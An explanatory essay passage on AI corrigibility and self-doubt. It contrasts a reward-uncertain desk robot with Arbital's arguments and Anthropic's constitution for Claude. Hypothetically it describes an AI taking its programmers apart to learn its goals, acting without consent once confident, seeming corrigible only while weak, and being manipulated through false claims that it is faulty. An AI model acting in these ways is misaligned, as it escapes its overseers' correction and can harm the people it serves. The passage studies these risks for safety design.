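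Belot's argument is about an infinite amount of evidence. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that his concerns largely disappear if we consider a very large but finite number of observations. No desk robot will see infinitely many drafts, so this reply has some force. But it doesn't help with the woman's two projects, where 100 drafts were enough to make the robot confidently wrong. The robot went wrong because it considered only two hypotheses, and abandoning countable additivity makes no difference when there are so few.

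Elga and Kevin Dorst have also used "modest" in another sense, closer to self-doubt, for an agent that is unsure whether its credences are the ones its evidence supports. A detective might be 0.8 confident that the butler did it but suspect that a better detective with the same clues would be at 0.6. She doubts her own reading of the evidence, and the desk robot has no such doubt. Dorst argues that evidence can sometimes warrant this modesty but should still guide what a person believes, so modesty does not entitle the detective to ignore the clues.

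### Deferring because one may be badly made

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to have a doubt of this kind about its whole design. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the goal as an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it. Like them, it would think that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that it would be dangerous for it to do anything large or strange without asking. If it calculated that an action had extremely high expected utility, it would treat the calculation as possibly mistaken and show it to them before acting.

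According to the article, simple forms of reward uncertainty would not produce this behaviour. An agent that is unsure of its utility function adds up the possibilities and takes the action with the highest total. If it also believes that its true utility function depends on facts about its programmers, a sufficiently advanced agent might take the programmers apart to learn those facts, then carry on without them. The article therefore proposes a kind of possible wrongness that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over", which it describes as hard to formalise.

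Arbital's article on fully updated deference suggests one possible answer, based on a decision theory puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose, Damascus or Aleppo. Choosing Aleppo is then evidence that Death will be there, and switching to Damascus is evidence that he will be there instead. An AI that believed its own meta-utility function was flawed would be in a similar position, except that it could also shut down. Shutting down might be its best choice, because it would not have to trust any conclusion about what to pursue. Some decision theories can represent the puzzle, but it is unclear whether any gives designers reasoning they could use.

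The article suggests that corrigibility may have a simple core, which would be the same even if aliens were building the AI. An AI might find this core by imagining that it was prone to errors and building another AI, then asking how it would want that AI to behave. But the article warns that such a principle would be difficult to test, since an AI that seemed corrigible while it was weaker than people might reason differently once it was stronger. It also recommends more specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button.

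A version of this reasoning appears in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic released the document in January 2026 and uses it to train the models. It gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, because training is imperfect. Any given Claude model could have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct them. Anthropic wants Claude to respect oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning".

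The reward-uncertain desk robot would not do that. It respects the woman's decision only while it expects to benefit from her knowledge, so its confidence is a reason to go ahead. In Anthropic's argument, Claude's confidence is a much weaker reason to do so, because a model with bad values could be equally confident.

In one passage, Anthropic says that if Claude finds itself being persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power would be beneficial, it should take this as a strong sign that someone has compromised or manipulated it. Claude should therefore treat the conclusion as evidence against the reasoning that led to it. The desk robot, by contrast, would act on an odd conclusion about the desk if the expected reward were high enough.

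Some of Anthropic's reasons for asking Claude to be cautious about acting independently concern how its circumstances differ from a human employee's, rather than faults in Claude. Suppose Claude finds what looks like evidence of a huge fraud while working for a client. It may not know whether there is an innocent explanation or whether an investigation is already under way. It often can't check the evidence or consult a colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. Its mistakes could also be repeated across many conversations. A perfectly designed agent in that position would have many of the same reasons for caution. Anthropic does add one reason about the reasoning itself, that a series of plausible steps can lead to a harmful conclusion.

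The constitution describes what Anthropic wants, and the company says Claude's behaviour may not always match it. A model trained on it might accept oversight without thinking about its own flaws, just as a robot with a compiled policy can ask at the right moment without calculating a posterior.

### Self-doubt as one more parameter

An engineer could try to give the desk robot self-doubt by adding a variable for whether its calculations are corrupt. Suppose the robot assigns this a probability of 0.1. If the calculations are corrupt, its figure of 0.999 is uninformative, and the woman is as likely to want the desk left alone as cleared. Its overall probability that she wants it cleared is then 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.95. The robot was previously ready to act without her, but it now waits, because acting is worth about 8.5 and waiting is worth about 9.0, even if she wrongly blocks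 5 per cent of good actions.

However, the robot can lose this doubt too as it gathers evidence. Suppose it has a self-test that has a 50% chance of detecting corrupt calculations if there are any. After one clean result, the probability of a fault falls from 0.1 to about 0.053, and the robot still waits. After a second, it falls to about 0.027 and the robot goes ahead, so self-doubt has kept her in charge of the desk for two more tests.

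If the tests are good, the robot is right to be reassured. But the claim that a test would reveal a fault half the time is another assumption, and the same fault might have corrupted the test. The engineer could add a variable for that possibility, with its own prior, and the robot could then become confident about that too. Each addition protects against one more kind of error, but the robot always uses some assumptions without doubting them. This is why Yudkowsky asked for something other than another uncertainty to sum over.

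Carey's override module and Anthropic's priority on oversight avoid the regress in another way. The system accepts correction because it may be flawed, but it is not supposed to decide each time whether it is flawed enough to need correction. Anthropic says that Claude's disposition to be safe must be robust to mistakes in Claude's ethics and to other people's arguments. A model that stopped supporting oversight after two clean self-tests would not meet this standard. The drawback is that the system may have to hold back even when acting would prevent something worse. Anthropic accepts this for its hard constraints, the few rules it wants Claude never to break.

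Self-doubt can also lead an agent away from true beliefs. If the robot at 0.999 is working perfectly, it loses about 0.5 on every desk by doubting itself, because it waits for a woman who sometimes says no by mistake. More seriously, anyone who can persuade the robot that it is faulty can influence what it does. Suppose the robot correctly recognises the heart tablets in the man's drawer, but a colleague who dislikes him tells it that its camera has been misreading labels, that the tablets are only old mints, and that it should throw them away. A robot that trusted its camera would refuse, but one that doubted itself might do as she asks.

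Designers can reduce this danger by designing robots to respond to self-doubt with caution instead of obedience. Anthropic says that being open to oversight does not mean blind obedience, and that Claude should prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action. A robot designed this way would accept that its camera might be faulty and leave the tablets in the drawer until somebody had checked. This works when waiting is harmless, but if the man had collapsed and needed his tablets, waiting for the check could seriously harm him.
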